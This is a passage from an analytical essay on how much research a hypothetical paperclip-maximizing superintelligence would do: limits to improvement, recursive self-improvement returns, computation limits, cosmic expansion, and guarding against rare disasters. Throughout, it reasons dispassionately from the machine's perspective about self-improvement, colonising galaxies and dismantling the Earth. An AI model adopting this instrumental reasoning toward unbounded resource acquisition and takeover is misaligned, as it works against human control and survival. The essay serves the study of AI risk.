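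A machine that mistook the limit of one design for the limit of all designs would stop looking for improvements too early. But even the highest limit for solar cells is only about 15 times the efficiency that Bell Labs achieved in 1954.

These examples may make ceilings look more common than they are, because no device can convert more than 100% of the energy it receives. Evolution is an example without such an obvious limit.

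### Bacteria that keep improving

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single ancestor. Every day, researchers move a hundredth of each population into fresh broth, where the bacteria compete for a small supply of sugar. They also freeze samples regularly, so they can later revive the ancestor and grow it together with its descendants to see which reproduces faster.

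Lenski and colleagues found in 2015 that the bacteria's fitness was still rising after 60,000 generations. In 1994, with data from 10,000 generations, Lenski and Michael Travisano had reported that fitness hardly changed over the last 5,000, which suggested it was approaching a ceiling. By 2013, Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski had data from 50,000 generations, and the bacteria were growing about 70% faster than their ancestor in direct competition. A power law, which has no ceiling, fitted their progress better than a curve with one. When the researchers fitted both curves to the first 20,000 generations alone, the power law accurately predicted the next 30,000, while the other curve predicted too little improvement.

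The bacteria's fitness rises with roughly the 0.1 power of the number of generations. The same power law gave the machine a research share of about 9%. The fitted curve implies that the bacteria would be almost five times as fit as their ancestor after 2.5 billion generations, or about a million years of daily transfers.

The experiment is good evidence that slow progress doesn't mean a ceiling is near. It is weaker evidence that there is no ceiling, because the power law would eventually have the bacteria dividing faster than chemistry allows. Unlike Lenski's team, the machine can calculate its ceiling by counting protons and neutrons instead of guessing from a trend. The bacteria may keep improving for a long time partly because evolution is a slow, inefficient search that relies on random mutations and can't plan a new design in advance.

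The most dramatic change in the experiment came after more than 31,000 generations, when one of the twelve populations evolved a way to eat citrate. The broth had always contained citrate, but *E. coli* normally cannot eat it when oxygen is present. With this new source of food, the population grew several times as dense. Learning to use dark matter would be a similar change for the machine. It could come long after the factories had stopped improving much, and it would be worth far more than another small improvement to them.

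### The cost of waiting

While the machine studied, galaxies would move permanently out of reach. Ord calculates that the reachable region loses about one part in five billion of its volume each year, which is close to the earlier figure of 18 billion stars a year out of 10^20. *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) agrees with Ord, putting the region's edge at a redshift (a measure of how much the expansion has stretched a galaxy's light) of about 1.8. A cruder argument on the EA Forum gives a similar result. The universe has existed for about 10 billion years, so we shouldn't expect it to lose much more than one part in 10 billion of its value each year.

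At Ord's rate, it takes about 50 million years to lose 1% of the region, so a discovery that raised the yield by 1% would be worth a delay of about that length. *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) argues that there is no need for a desperate rush into space, because what matters is the relative loss. Bostrom (2003) similarly found that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. But Ord estimates that waiting a billion years would lose about 20% of the reachable galaxies, and waiting 10 billion years about 80%.

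The closer the machine's method is to perfect, the less time it is worth waiting for a better one. If the method were within one part in a million of perfect, it would be worth waiting only about 5,000 years for a perfect one. If it were within one part in five billion, it would be worth waiting only one year.

Faster probes would justify a longer delay than better factories would. The reachable volume grows with the cube of a probe's speed, so probes that were 1% faster would reach about 3% more matter, which would justify a delay of about 150 million years. Raising their speed from 50% to 90% of the speed of light would give the machine nearly six times as much matter.

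The machine would lose little by letting the stars burn while it waited. They will radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as starlight, according to Ord, and the helium they produce can still be used to make iron.

### Research while the probes travel

Most research wouldn't delay the launch, because the machine could send the results to its probes later. Suppose the probes travel at 90% of the speed of light, and the machine discovers a better method a million years after the launch. If we ignore the expansion of space, a radio signal sent then would reach the first probes ten million years after they left, when they were nine million light-years away. Most of their target galaxies would be billions of light-years away, so the probes would receive the new method long before they arrived.

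The expansion of the universe also limits which galaxies signals can reach. For probes at this speed, results would have to leave home within about 1.7 billion years to reach the most distant galaxies on the probes' route. Nearer galaxies could receive results sent later. The machine would need to finish some research before the launch, since the probes would have to survive the journey, receive instructions and build whatever factory those instructions described.

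Better probes might not be worth waiting for. If the machine launched slower probes first and sent others at 99% of the speed of light a million years later, the faster probes would overtake the slower ones within ten million years. Bostrom points out that one successful self-copying probe could be enough to start colonizing much of the universe, so an early launch could take very few resources. A 1% gain in yield may be worth 50 million years of delay, but the machine would seldom have to accept such a delay.

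Groups of galaxies would eventually be unable to share results. Ord estimates that in about 150 billion years, the expansion of the universe will have cut off each group from all the others. Our own group contains 55 of the roughly 20 billion galaxies now within reach, or about three billionths of them. After the separation, a discovery made here could help only those 55, and every other group would have to make the same discovery for itself.

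### Why late discoveries are worth less

A new method can improve only the matter that the machine hasn't yet converted. Ord calculates that probes at a constant speed would reach half of the galaxies available to them within 30 billion years, 90% within 60 billion and 99% within 100 billion. If the machine converted each galaxy as soon as it arrived, a method that raised the yield by 1% would lose value as follows:

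| When the machine finds the method | Stock not yet converted | Value of the method |
|---|---|---|
| Before production | 100% | 10^18 stars |
| After 30 billion years | 50% | 5 × 10^17 stars |
| After 60 billion years | 10% | 10^17 stars |
| After 100 billion years | 1% | 10^16 stars |

These values are slightly too high for the later discoveries, because the machine would convert more matter while news of them traveled. Even the last discovery would justify a huge research project, but the improvements would probably be smaller by then. If a discovery after 100 billion years raised the yield by only one part in 100,000, it would be worth 10^13 stars, a hundred-thousandth of what a 1% improvement was worth at the start.

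The machine could keep its discoveries valuable for longer by postponing production. The goal of making as many paperclips as possible has no deadline, and the expansion of the universe can't pull apart a galaxy the machine already controls. It could therefore collect most of its matter before making anything, which fits Yudkowsky's suggestion that a long period of harvesting might come first. But stored matter could be lost in accidents, and distant copies of the machine might drift into other goals. If the machine expected to lose 1% of its stored matter every billion years, it should start production once it expected another billion years of research to raise the yield by less than 1%.

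The machine could also correct some early mistakes. Melting a kilogram of iron takes a little over a million joules, while making that kilogram from hydrogen and helium releases about 6 × 10^14 joules. By saving a tiny fraction of this energy, the machine could later melt down all its paperclips and remake them, for example if it discovered that its goal allowed a lighter design. But finding a better way to catch the debris from its fusion plants would not recover matter that had already escaped.

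## How far the agent can improve its own intelligence

A paperclip maximizer would do all its research with its own mind, so a better mind would make every other project easier. Bostrom expects many kinds of agent to want more intelligence for this reason. The case is strongest for an agent that has an open-ended goal and could become the first superintelligence, because it might then control every star it could reach.

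Under the simplest ceiling curve, the machine's best choice was to spend 10^10 stars on research, which left its method one part in 10^10 short of perfect. Over a stock of 10^20 stars, that shortfall wastes another 10^10 stars, for a total loss of 2 × 10^10. If the machine first became a hundred times better at research, spending 10^9 stars on research would bring its method within one part in 10^11 of perfect, and the total loss would fall to 2 × 10^9. The machine should therefore be willing to spend up to 1.8 × 10^10 stars on becoming that much better, which is more than it would otherwise have spent on all its research. It would want to do this early, before it had used up the resources that better research could save.

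### When one improvement pays for the next

In 1965, I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could design an even better one, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion".

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argues that the key issue is how much each improvement helps produce the next. He compares this to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. The team tracked *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron led to. While *k* was below 1, the reaction could not sustain itself. When Fermi had a control rod pulled out far enough, *k* rose to 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes.

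For a mind, *k* is the size of the further improvement that each improvement makes possible. If the first improvement is *g*, the total is

*g* × (1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + …)

Suppose the first improvement adds 10 points on some scale of ability. If *k* is 0.5, the next ones add 5 points, 2.5 points and so on, and the total never exceeds 20. If *k* is 1.5, they add 15 points, 22.5 points and so on, and the total passes 1,000 after ten improvements. In practice *k* would change, and it would have to fall below 1 near any ceiling on ability.

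Yudkowsky gives an argument for each outcome. The pessimistic argument is that most search problems need exponentially more computing for each equal improvement in performance, so ability grows only with the logarithm of the work. A machine that put 1,000 units of work into itself would gain ln 1,000, or about 6.908 units. If it added those to the original 1,000 and tried again, it would gain about 6.915 units instead, and further rounds would add almost nothing.

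The optimistic argument comes from human evolution. It didn't take evolution ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it took to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. People have also never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas a machine could. The pace of evolution is some evidence that returns hadn't collapsed over the range of minds that evolution produced, but it is much weaker evidence about minds far above that range.

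How fast the agent improves is a separate question from how far it can improve. In a toy example by Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of machine learning, computers double in speed after every two years of research, and the researchers are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the last, so the speed becomes infinite after four years. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this can happen only if the time for each cycle of improvement shrinks toward zero. He thinks this is very unlikely, because a successor to today's chip-making technology could take decades to design, and better ways to train an AI take months. Progress might speed up for a while, then continue at a fast but steady rate, and finally level off.

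A paperclip maximizer would have little reason to care which of these happened. Galaxies move out of reach so slowly that a delay of 10,000 years would lose only two parts in a million of the matter it could reach, and the machine could launch its probes in the meantime. It would care more about how capable it could eventually become and how much matter that would take.

### Evidence on the returns

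If each doubling of research ability takes *h* times as much research as the one before, and the machine does research twice as fast after each doubling, then each doubling takes

*h*/2

times as long as the last. Progress accelerates if *h* is below 2 and slows down if it is above 2.

The best-known evidence on *h* is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which Bloom and colleagues reported the nearly twentyfold rise in research effort on computer chips between 1971 and 2014. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 22 times in that period, so each doubling took about 1.14 times as much research as the last. In every area they studied in detail, keeping up the same rate of growth took more and more research. For the American economy as a whole, their estimates imply that each doubling of productivity takes more than eight times as much research as the last.

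The philosopher David Thorstad uses findings like these in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) to argue that runaway growth in intelligence is unlikely. He adds that one component that is hard to improve can hold back a whole system, and that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only steady gains in performance, as in chess.

Evidence of this last kind depends on the scale used. Ord points out that chess ratings are logarithmic, so a steady rise in a program's rating means an exponential rise in its odds of beating a given opponent. The chip figures also fit Thorstad's argument poorly. If the chip designers had been programs running on their own chips, *h* would have been well below 2, and each doubling would have taken only 57% as long as the last, because the designers would have improved quickly enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

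In a 2025 study for the research organization Forethought, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated the returns to research on AI software. They asked what would happen if AI fully automated AI research while the supply of chips stayed the same. In their central estimate, software efficiency doubles 1.2 times each time the total research effort to date doubles, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

| Area | Research for each doubling, relative to the last (*h*) | Time for each doubling, relative to the last |
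|---|---|---|
| Transistors on a chip | 1.14 | 0.57 |
| American productivity | 8.6 | 4.3 |
| AI software, low estimate | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| AI software, central estimate | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| AI software, high estimate | 1.2 | 0.6 |

Davidson and Houlden also estimated that software efficiency could increase tenfold another 6 to 16 times after that point before reaching its limit, based partly on a comparison with how efficiently people learn. They gave a 60% chance that software alone would bring more than three years of progress in under a year, and a 20% chance that it would bring more than ten. Nobody has built software close to these limits, so the estimates rest heavily on judgment. Ord adds that models of this kind describe growth in the amount of AI labor, which may differ from growth in intelligence.

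Even at the slowest rate in the table, a paperclip maximizer would keep getting better at research. If its first doubling took one year and each later one took 4.3 times as long as the last, it would be a thousand times better in about 650,000 years. That would be far too slow to matter to people alive today, but the machine would lose about a hundredth of a percent of its stock, even if it put off everything else until then. Thorstad's evidence is therefore stronger against a sudden explosion than against an eventual one. The machine's ability would stay low forever only if there were a ceiling on it.

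### What the speed-up at Anthropic can show

The most direct evidence about present-day AI is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and some of its staff spent eleven weeks working at the AI company Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined set of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI's help with the research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause it.

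Doubling the pace of AI progress may require research work to speed up far more than twofold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasons that algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast, because they are only one source of progress. Finding better algorithms takes computing power for experiments as well as labor. If computing power and labor matter equally, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises this to roughly ten times because the easy ideas also run out sooner. Returns therefore diminish steeply, but they were still large enough for progress to accelerate.

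Davidson (2026) concludes in *Updates from METR report* that the finding rules out the view that a shortage of computing power would prevent any speed-up from extra labor. A shortage could still slow progress later, and he thinks the evidence on whether progress will keep accelerating "could go either way".

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, although Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this. METR's assessment supports the view that AI research at Anthropic is not yet close to a ceiling, but we can't tell from one year of faster progress how far away a ceiling is. Ord proves that returns over a limited period can't be used to predict whether growth will explode, because that depends on what happens afterwards.

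The tests have a maximum score too, and METR notes that Anthropic's models are getting close to it on many of them. A model that answers every question correctly may still have a great deal of room to improve, but the test can't measure any further improvement. The tests also consist of well-specified tasks, so they may be a poor guide to the open-ended research that a paperclip maximizer would need.

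### Physical limits on computing

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information at a temperature *T* gives off heat of at least

*k*(B) × *T* × ln 2

where *k*(B) is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.4 × 10^−23 joules per degree. At room temperature, the limit is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. A modern AI chip uses more than a hundred million times as much energy for each arithmetic operation, though a single operation can erase many bits.

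The Sun's output could power about 10^47 bit erasures a second at Landauer's limit. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^15 to 10^16 operations a second. Even if each operation took a thousand erasures, the Sun could power the equivalent of 10^28 brains.

A computer could also avoid most erasures. Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that an operation in principle gives off no heat if its input can be worked out from its output. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 how to do any computation with such operations. In practice, computers make errors, and correcting them means erasing the information about what went wrong.

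Lloyd derives a second limit, on speed. A system with energy *E* can perform at most

2*E*/(π*ħ*)

operations a second, where *ħ* is Planck's reduced constant. For his "ultimate laptop", which has a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one liter, this comes to 5.4 × 10^50. Reaching that speed would mean using all the energy locked up in the laptop's mass for computing, so it would be a ball of radiation at hundreds of millions of degrees. Lloyd warns that nobody may ever get near some of his limits.

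*Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* takes gravity into account and puts the limit a thousand times below Lloyd's for a computer doing many operations at once, and a billion times below it for one doing them in sequence. A more realistic one-kilogram computer that stored its information in atomic nuclei could do about 10^40 operations a second. That is still over a hundred trillion times as many as all human brains together, and the computer would use only about one part in 10^50 of the agent's stock of matter.

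Thinking might reduce the number of paperclips the machine can make by very little. Fusing a star like the Sun into iron releases about 1.2 × 10^45 joules, enough for 4 × 10^65 bit erasures at room temperature. The machine would release this energy anyway in making iron, and it could turn its computers into paperclips at the end. So it could do an enormous amount of thinking while its research share, measured in lost paperclips, stayed close to zero. Experiments that scattered or destroyed matter would lose more paperclips.

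Making a computer larger would not speed up every kind of reasoning. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross our galaxy, so a computer that size would have to work as many separate minds that rarely communicated. This would suit a search that divides easily into parts, but it would not help with reasoning in which each step depends on the one before.

### Problems that grow faster than computers

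Some problems get harder so quickly as they grow that even these computers would make little difference. Suppose the machine is choosing which of *n* possible features to include in a factory, and the features interact so unpredictably that it has to check every combination. As with Jones's recipes, each extra feature doubles the number of combinations, so a computer twice as fast could handle only one more feature in the same time.

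If checking a combination took one operation, Lloyd's ultimate laptop could handle 193 features in a year. If the machine turned its whole stock of 10^20 stars into ultimate laptops and ran them for ten billion years, it could handle 393. A quantum computer could roughly double both figures with an algorithm that Lov Grover published in 1996, which cuts the number of steps to about its square root. After that, each doubling of speed would still add only two features.

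Real engineering problems are rarely this bad, because they have structure that a clever method can use. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is a standard example of a hard problem, and 100 cities already have about 10^156 possible routes. Yet in 2006 a team led by the mathematician David Applegate finished proving which route through 85,900 points was shortest. For much larger problems, programs routinely find routes within about 1% of the best.

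A paperclip maximizer would therefore gain far more from better methods than from bigger computers, and it would usually accept a nearly perfect answer. When it needed a perfect one, the computation required would grow exponentially with the number of features, which would limit how much of its stock it used. Once it had the best methods it could find, enlarging its computer from one star to 5% of the stock would let it handle only about 62 more features.

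### Forecasts that better data hardly improve

In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a simple computer model of the weather from a printout that had rounded 0.506127 to 0.506. The new forecast soon looked nothing like the old one. In a chaotic system like this, small errors grow by a constant factor each day, so forecasting one more day ahead requires data that is more accurate by the same factor.

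The planets' orbits are chaotic too. The astronomer Jacques Laskar calculated that an error of 15 meters in the Earth's position today would grow to about 150 meters in 10 million years and to 150 million kilometers, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, in 100 million years. Because the error grows tenfold every 10 million years, measurements a thousand times more precise would extend the forecast by only 30 million years. Knowing the Earth's position to within the width of an atom would extend it by about 110 million years.

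More intelligence can't get around this limit, because the missing information has to come from the world. Ord makes the same point about research in general, saying that even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments.

But a machine that can act has less need to predict. If it planned to dismantle the Earth this century, it wouldn't need to know where the Earth would otherwise be in 100 million years. A probe can correct its course as it travels, and a factory can measure its temperature and adjust. Chaos would limit the machine most where it could neither control a system nor wait to observe it, as with the distant future of galaxies it hadn't yet reached. Other agents can be harder to predict than planets, but a singleton has no serious rivals whose actions it must predict.

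### Whether intelligence has a maximum

These ceilings limit what an intelligent agent can do with its computers and data. Hutter, a computer scientist, asks whether intelligence itself has an upper limit.

Improvement clearly has a limit in tic-tac-toe. There is a perfect strategy that a child can learn, and nobody can play better than that, however fast they think. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to follow every line of play to the end of the game, but no existing computer could do that. Hutter thinks there might be enough matter in the universe to build a perfect chess player, though probably not a perfect Go player. A player of either game could keep improving for a very long time, but only toward a fixed limit.

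For the real world, Hutter uses a definition he developed with Shane Legg, in which intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent's score, from 0 to 1, is its average success over all the environments a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more. An imaginary agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score by considering every computable explanation of what it has seen and planning perfectly on that basis. No real computer can run AIXI, but better and better machines could approach it.

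Hutter concedes that, at face value, such a maximum would make an intelligence explosion impossible. However, the maximum comes partly from the choice of scale, because an average of success rates can't exceed 1. If *I* is the score, one could instead measure intelligence by 1/(1 − *I*), which rises without limit as *I* approaches 1. Hutter finds the original scale more natural, but notes that a tiny advantage could decide a contest between two nearly perfect agents.

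That reason for wanting the last tiny improvement doesn't apply to a singleton. A paperclip maximizer would value a rise from 0.999 to 0.9999 on Hutter's scale only for the extra paperclips it produced.

Nobody knows how close humans already are to the maximum intelligence. Hutter says he can't rule out that we are near it, but he doubts it, because humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs than worms, in ways that go beyond speed. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarizes a similar example from the computer scientist Toby Walsh, in which a dog would never beat a decent human at chess, no matter how much we sped up its thinking. Likewise, a machine with nearly unlimited computing power could still be held back by the way it thinks.

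### When more intelligence stops being useful

The machine would stop improving its intelligence when it reached either a ceiling on ability, beyond which it could not become more intelligent, or a ceiling on usefulness, beyond which more intelligence would not get it any more paperclips.

How useful self-improvement is depends heavily on which of the two earlier curves of return applies. On the simplest ceiling curve, becoming a hundred times better at research saves nine-tenths of what the machine would otherwise lose, and each further hundredfold improvement saves only a tenth as much as the one before. Under the power law, each hundredfold improvement raises output by about 58%, so the machine would give up about a third of its stock for it every time.

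| Hundredfold improvement in research ability | Most the machine should spend, ceiling curve | Most the machine should spend, power law |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.8 × 10^10 stars | about a third of the stock |
| Second | 1.8 × 10^9 stars | about a third of what is left |
| Third | 1.8 × 10^8 stars | about a third of what is left |
| Eighth | 1,800 stars | about a third of what is left |
| Tenth | 18 stars | about a third of what is left |

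The top of Davidson and Houlden's range is sixteen tenfold gains in software efficiency. If research ability rose in proportion to efficiency, those gains would equal eight successive 100-fold improvements in research ability. On the ceiling curve, the machine would be willing to use up to 1,800 stars to make the eighth. The power law can't hold forever either, because it would eventually require the machine to make more iron than the available protons and neutrons allow.

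More intelligence therefore stops being useful mostly because the agent can convert only so much matter into what its goal requires. A machine that already turned all its matter into iron, with almost no waste, would have nothing to gain from a mind a million times better, so it might decide not to build one even if it knew exactly how. Only an agent that valued intelligence for its own sake would have a reason to keep improving its mind. The philosopher Nick Land claims that intelligence comes to value itself in this way.

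The machine might find it hard to recognize this point, because it would have to judge what a more intelligent version of itself could discover. But it could work out how much was left to discover. If it had already fused all the ordinary matter within reach, the only large gain left in known physics would come from dark matter, which could multiply its iron by 6.4. A 1% chance that a better mind would find a way to use dark matter would raise its expected output by 5.4% and justify spending about 5% of the stock. If the machine put the chance at one in a trillion, it would spend at most about 5 × 10^8 stars.

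Improvements in intelligence might also become useful again after a long gap. Suppose learning to use dark matter took a mind a thousand times better than the machine's, and no smaller improvement helped. The machine would have to value the thousandfold improvement as a whole, as with research projects that are useful only in combination. Because thinking uses so little of the stock of resources, the machine could continue through many useless improvements, as long as it saw a reasonable chance that the final one would help.

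## Research against rare events

Even after a paperclip maximizer had stopped finding useful improvements to its factories, it could still lose its matter to a disaster. Research that made a disaster less likely would be worth up to

chance of the disaster × what the machine would lose × fraction of the risk that the research removes

This follows from the value-of-information formula, since research can remove a risk only by leading the machine to act differently.

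Suppose there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that something will destroy the whole stock of 10^20 stars, and research would halve that chance. The research is worth up to 10^−12 × 10^20 × 0.5 = 5 × 10^7 stars. Fifty million stars could supply a vast research program, but they are only one part in two trillion of the stock. Any precautions based on the research would also have to use stars from the same fifty million.

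Halving the risk again would be worth half as much, and the twenty-seventh halving would be worth less than one star. All research on this danger could be worth at most 10^8 stars. A similar limit applies to all dangers combined. If the machine has a 1% chance of losing everything to some disaster, it should spend at most 1% of its stock on preventing disasters. So research against disasters could take up a large share of the stock only if the machine were in serious danger.

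*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) warns against two errors that could distort this calculation. One is to confuse the risk in a single period with the risk over all time. If the chance of disaster is one in a trillion per century and production takes 100 billion years, the total chance is about 0.1%. Halving the risk in every century is worth up to 5 × 10^16 stars, while halving it for one century is worth 5 × 10^7. The other error is to ignore background risk. If other dangers had a 90% chance of destroying the stock anyway, both figures would fall by 90%, because the machine would probably lose whatever the research had saved.

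*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses Pascal's mugging, the objection that if tiny chances matter, a large enough imagined disaster could rule out almost any action. A finite stock removes much of this problem, because a danger with a chance below one in 10^20 isn't worth using even one star to prevent. Goals that allow unlimited gains are harder to deal with. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, add that some imagined dangers cancel out. Nobody knows of any way that dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so.

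### Decay of the vacuum

In physics, the vacuum is the state that the fields filling space settle into when no particles are present. Our vacuum may be only metastable, meaning it has lasted so far but a lower-energy state exists. If a small region dropped into that state, it would form a bubble that expanded at nearly the speed of light and destroyed everything in its path.

*The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (Stone, Saleh and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey sent to 105 physicists, 20 of whom replied. On average, they gave a 45.6% chance that our vacuum is metastable, but their estimates and reasons varied widely. Seven gave between 70 and 95%, because the Standard Model predicts a metastable vacuum when physicists put in the measured masses of particles. Another seven gave 10% or less, and many of them doubted that the Standard Model holds at very high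 energies. The remaining six chose 50%, often to indicate that nobody can know yet.

A telescope would give no useful warning, because the bubble would arrive almost as soon as its light. In *Surviving in a Metastable de Sitter Space-Time*, Kashyap, Mondal and colleagues (2015) add that no direct experiment could measure the decay rate without destroying the experimenter. The machine would have to rely on theory and indirect evidence. Stone's respondents most often asked for theories that go beyond the Standard Model, and some wanted more precise measurements of the Higgs boson.

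Kashyap and colleagues explain that a heavy field could have almost no effect at ordinary energies and still cause the vacuum to decay at any rate whatsoever. Carroll's argument that manufacturers can ignore undiscovered heavy particles therefore doesn't apply to vacuum decay, which is one of the few reasons a manufacturer might have to study physics at the highest energies.

It is less clear what the machine would do with the answer. Kashyap and colleagues recommend spreading out, because the expansion of the universe eventually separates distant settlements so far that no single bubble can reach them all. If *n* settlements are independent, the last survivor can expect to last

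1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*

times as long as a single settlement would. Two settlements give a factor of 1.5, and a billion give about 21. This would matter to a civilization that wanted some part of itself to survive. But each settlement is still as likely to be destroyed as before, so spreading out doesn't increase the average number that survive. A machine that wanted as many paperclips as possible would spread out to collect matter and would gain nothing further from the separation.

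Knowing the decay rate could still affect when the machine started production. If paperclips counted even after a bubble had destroyed them, a high decay rate would be a reason to start sooner. If the paperclips had to last, starting sooner wouldn't help, and the machine would mainly want to know whether its own activities could cause a bubble.

### Errors in the accepted physics

The machine could also be wrong about a danger it had already studied. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg point out that a safety calculation gives the chance of disaster only on the assumption that its argument is sound. The full chance is

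P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the true figure is just over one in a million. Allowing for error raises the estimate, even though the error could be in either direction, because a figure so close to zero can rise much further than it can fall.

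Suppose this report were about the machine's plan for storing its matter, and the catastrophe would destroy the whole stock. A second, independent argument with the same reliability would fail together with the first only one time in a million. If the machine could switch to a safe plan whenever the second argument exposed a flaw, that check would be worth nearly a millionth of the stock, or 10^14 stars. The next check would be worth 10^11 stars, and the sixth less than one star.

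Real checks are rarely independent, though. Ord and colleagues divide possible flaws into mistakes of calculation, of modeling and of theory. They suggest people make a mistake in perhaps one simple calculation in a thousand. A machine could do far better by checking every step, but those checks would not reveal a process it had left out of its model. The American nuclear test Castle Bravo in 1954 exploded with the force of 15 million tons of TNT instead of the predicted 4 to 8 million, because the designers had overlooked what lithium-7 would contribute.

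Errors in a theory are even harder to catch. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactive decay produces heat. A thousand physicists repeating the calculation would have made the same mistake. To look for errors like this, the machine would need to test its theories under new conditions and compare predictions from different theories. Ord and colleagues also recommend having a separate team try to show that the danger is real.

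### Slow faults in copied machinery

A machine spread over a billion galaxies would probably use the same few designs everywhere, so a hidden fault in one design would be in every copy of it. Ord and colleagues give two examples from computing. A bug in a widely used Java search routine went undetected for nine years because it caused errors only in very long lists. In 1993, a single flaw in Intel's Pentium chip affected between three and five million processors.

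Suppose a fault has a one in a million chance of destroying everything in a galaxy. If the galaxies fail independently and at different times, about a thousand of the billion will fail. The machine can study the first few failures and send a repair to the rest. If the fault instead depends on something they all share, such as a clock that runs out of digits on a certain date, then either nothing happens or every galaxy fails at once. Without repairs, the average loss is 10^14 stars in both cases. But a shared fault leaves no early failures to study, so only research done in advance can reduce the loss.

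Backups are also less useful when they are identical copies. If two controllers each have a one in a million chance of failing and their failures are independent, both will fail only one time in a trillion. But if the same fault makes both fail, the second controller adds no protection.

To study rare faults, the machine could run some copies with their clocks set ahead, or at higher temperatures and heavier loads than the rest would ever face. Some kinds of aging can't be sped up reliably, so a few copies would have to be older than all the others. The machine could also build several different designs, even if some were slightly less efficient. Doing so would use more matter than the tests, but it might protect against faults that no test had found.

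### Other civilizations

The machine could lose part of its stock if it met another civilization, although the basic case assumes that it has no serious rivals. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, suggest that an AI might simulate the evolution of life on Earth to estimate how likely such a meeting is. The simulations could help to locate the "Great Filter", whatever step makes it so rare for lifeless matter to develop into a civilization that spreads through space. If simulated life almost never got past one of the early steps, for instance, the machine could expect few other civilizations. Sotala and Gloor worry that detailed simulations might contain conscious beings and repeat the suffering of wild animals throughout evolution.

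This would be a large scientific project by human standards, covering subjects such as biology, psychology and sociology. The machine would stop running simulations once a better estimate no longer changed how it prepared.

### Whether the research would end

The machine could study some dangers once and store the answer. If it found a theory that showed the vacuum was stable, and had checked the theory as thoroughly as was worthwhile, it would have no reason to repeat the work. It would also need to investigate a fault in a standard design only once, as long as the design and its surroundings stayed the same.

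The machine would have to keep watching for other dangers that change over time, but only where a warning would leave it time to act. Machinery wears out, nearby stars move, dark energy might change, and another civilization could arrive. If the machine set aside one star in each of its billion galaxies to power instruments, it would use one in 10^11 of its stars. Most of this work would be routine monitoring, which might continue for as long as the machine had anything to protect without producing any new science.

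### Why idle laboratories are worth keeping

When the machine had no more research worth doing, it could turn its laboratories into paperclips, but it might need them again if a new danger appeared. Economists have studied a similar choice in conservation. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced quasi-option value, which many economists now call option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

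Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains it with a tract of land that someone could develop now or later. Developing it now rules out preserving it later. Leaving it alone keeps both choices open until the owner knows more about what each is worth. In this model,

option value = E[max(preserve, develop)] − max(E[preserve], E[develop])

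where E means the expected value. The first term is what the owner can expect from waiting and then choosing with better information. The second is what the owner can expect from fixing the later decision now. The difference can't be negative, for the same reason that free information can't hurt an ideal agent.

Suppose the machine's laboratories contain 10^9 stars' worth of matter, and there is a one in 10^11 chance of a danger appearing that would destroy half the stock unless the laboratories found a way to stop it. The machine would know in time whether the danger had appeared.

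| Plan | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Convert the laboratories now | 10^9 stars |
| Keep them permanently | 5 × 10^8 stars |
| Keep them idle, and convert them if no danger appears | 1.5 × 10^9 stars |

A machine that compared only the first two plans would convert its laboratories. It would do better to wait, and the option value is 5 × 10^8 stars. Running the laboratories while it waited would use up energy and materials, and would add nothing if there were no useful questions to work on. Option value is therefore a reason to keep the ability to do research, but it doesn't require the machine to do any.

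The argument holds only if the machine learns something while it waits. If no observation could reveal the danger in advance, idle laboratories would never get a useful problem to solve. They would therefore need at least some working instruments to watch for danger.

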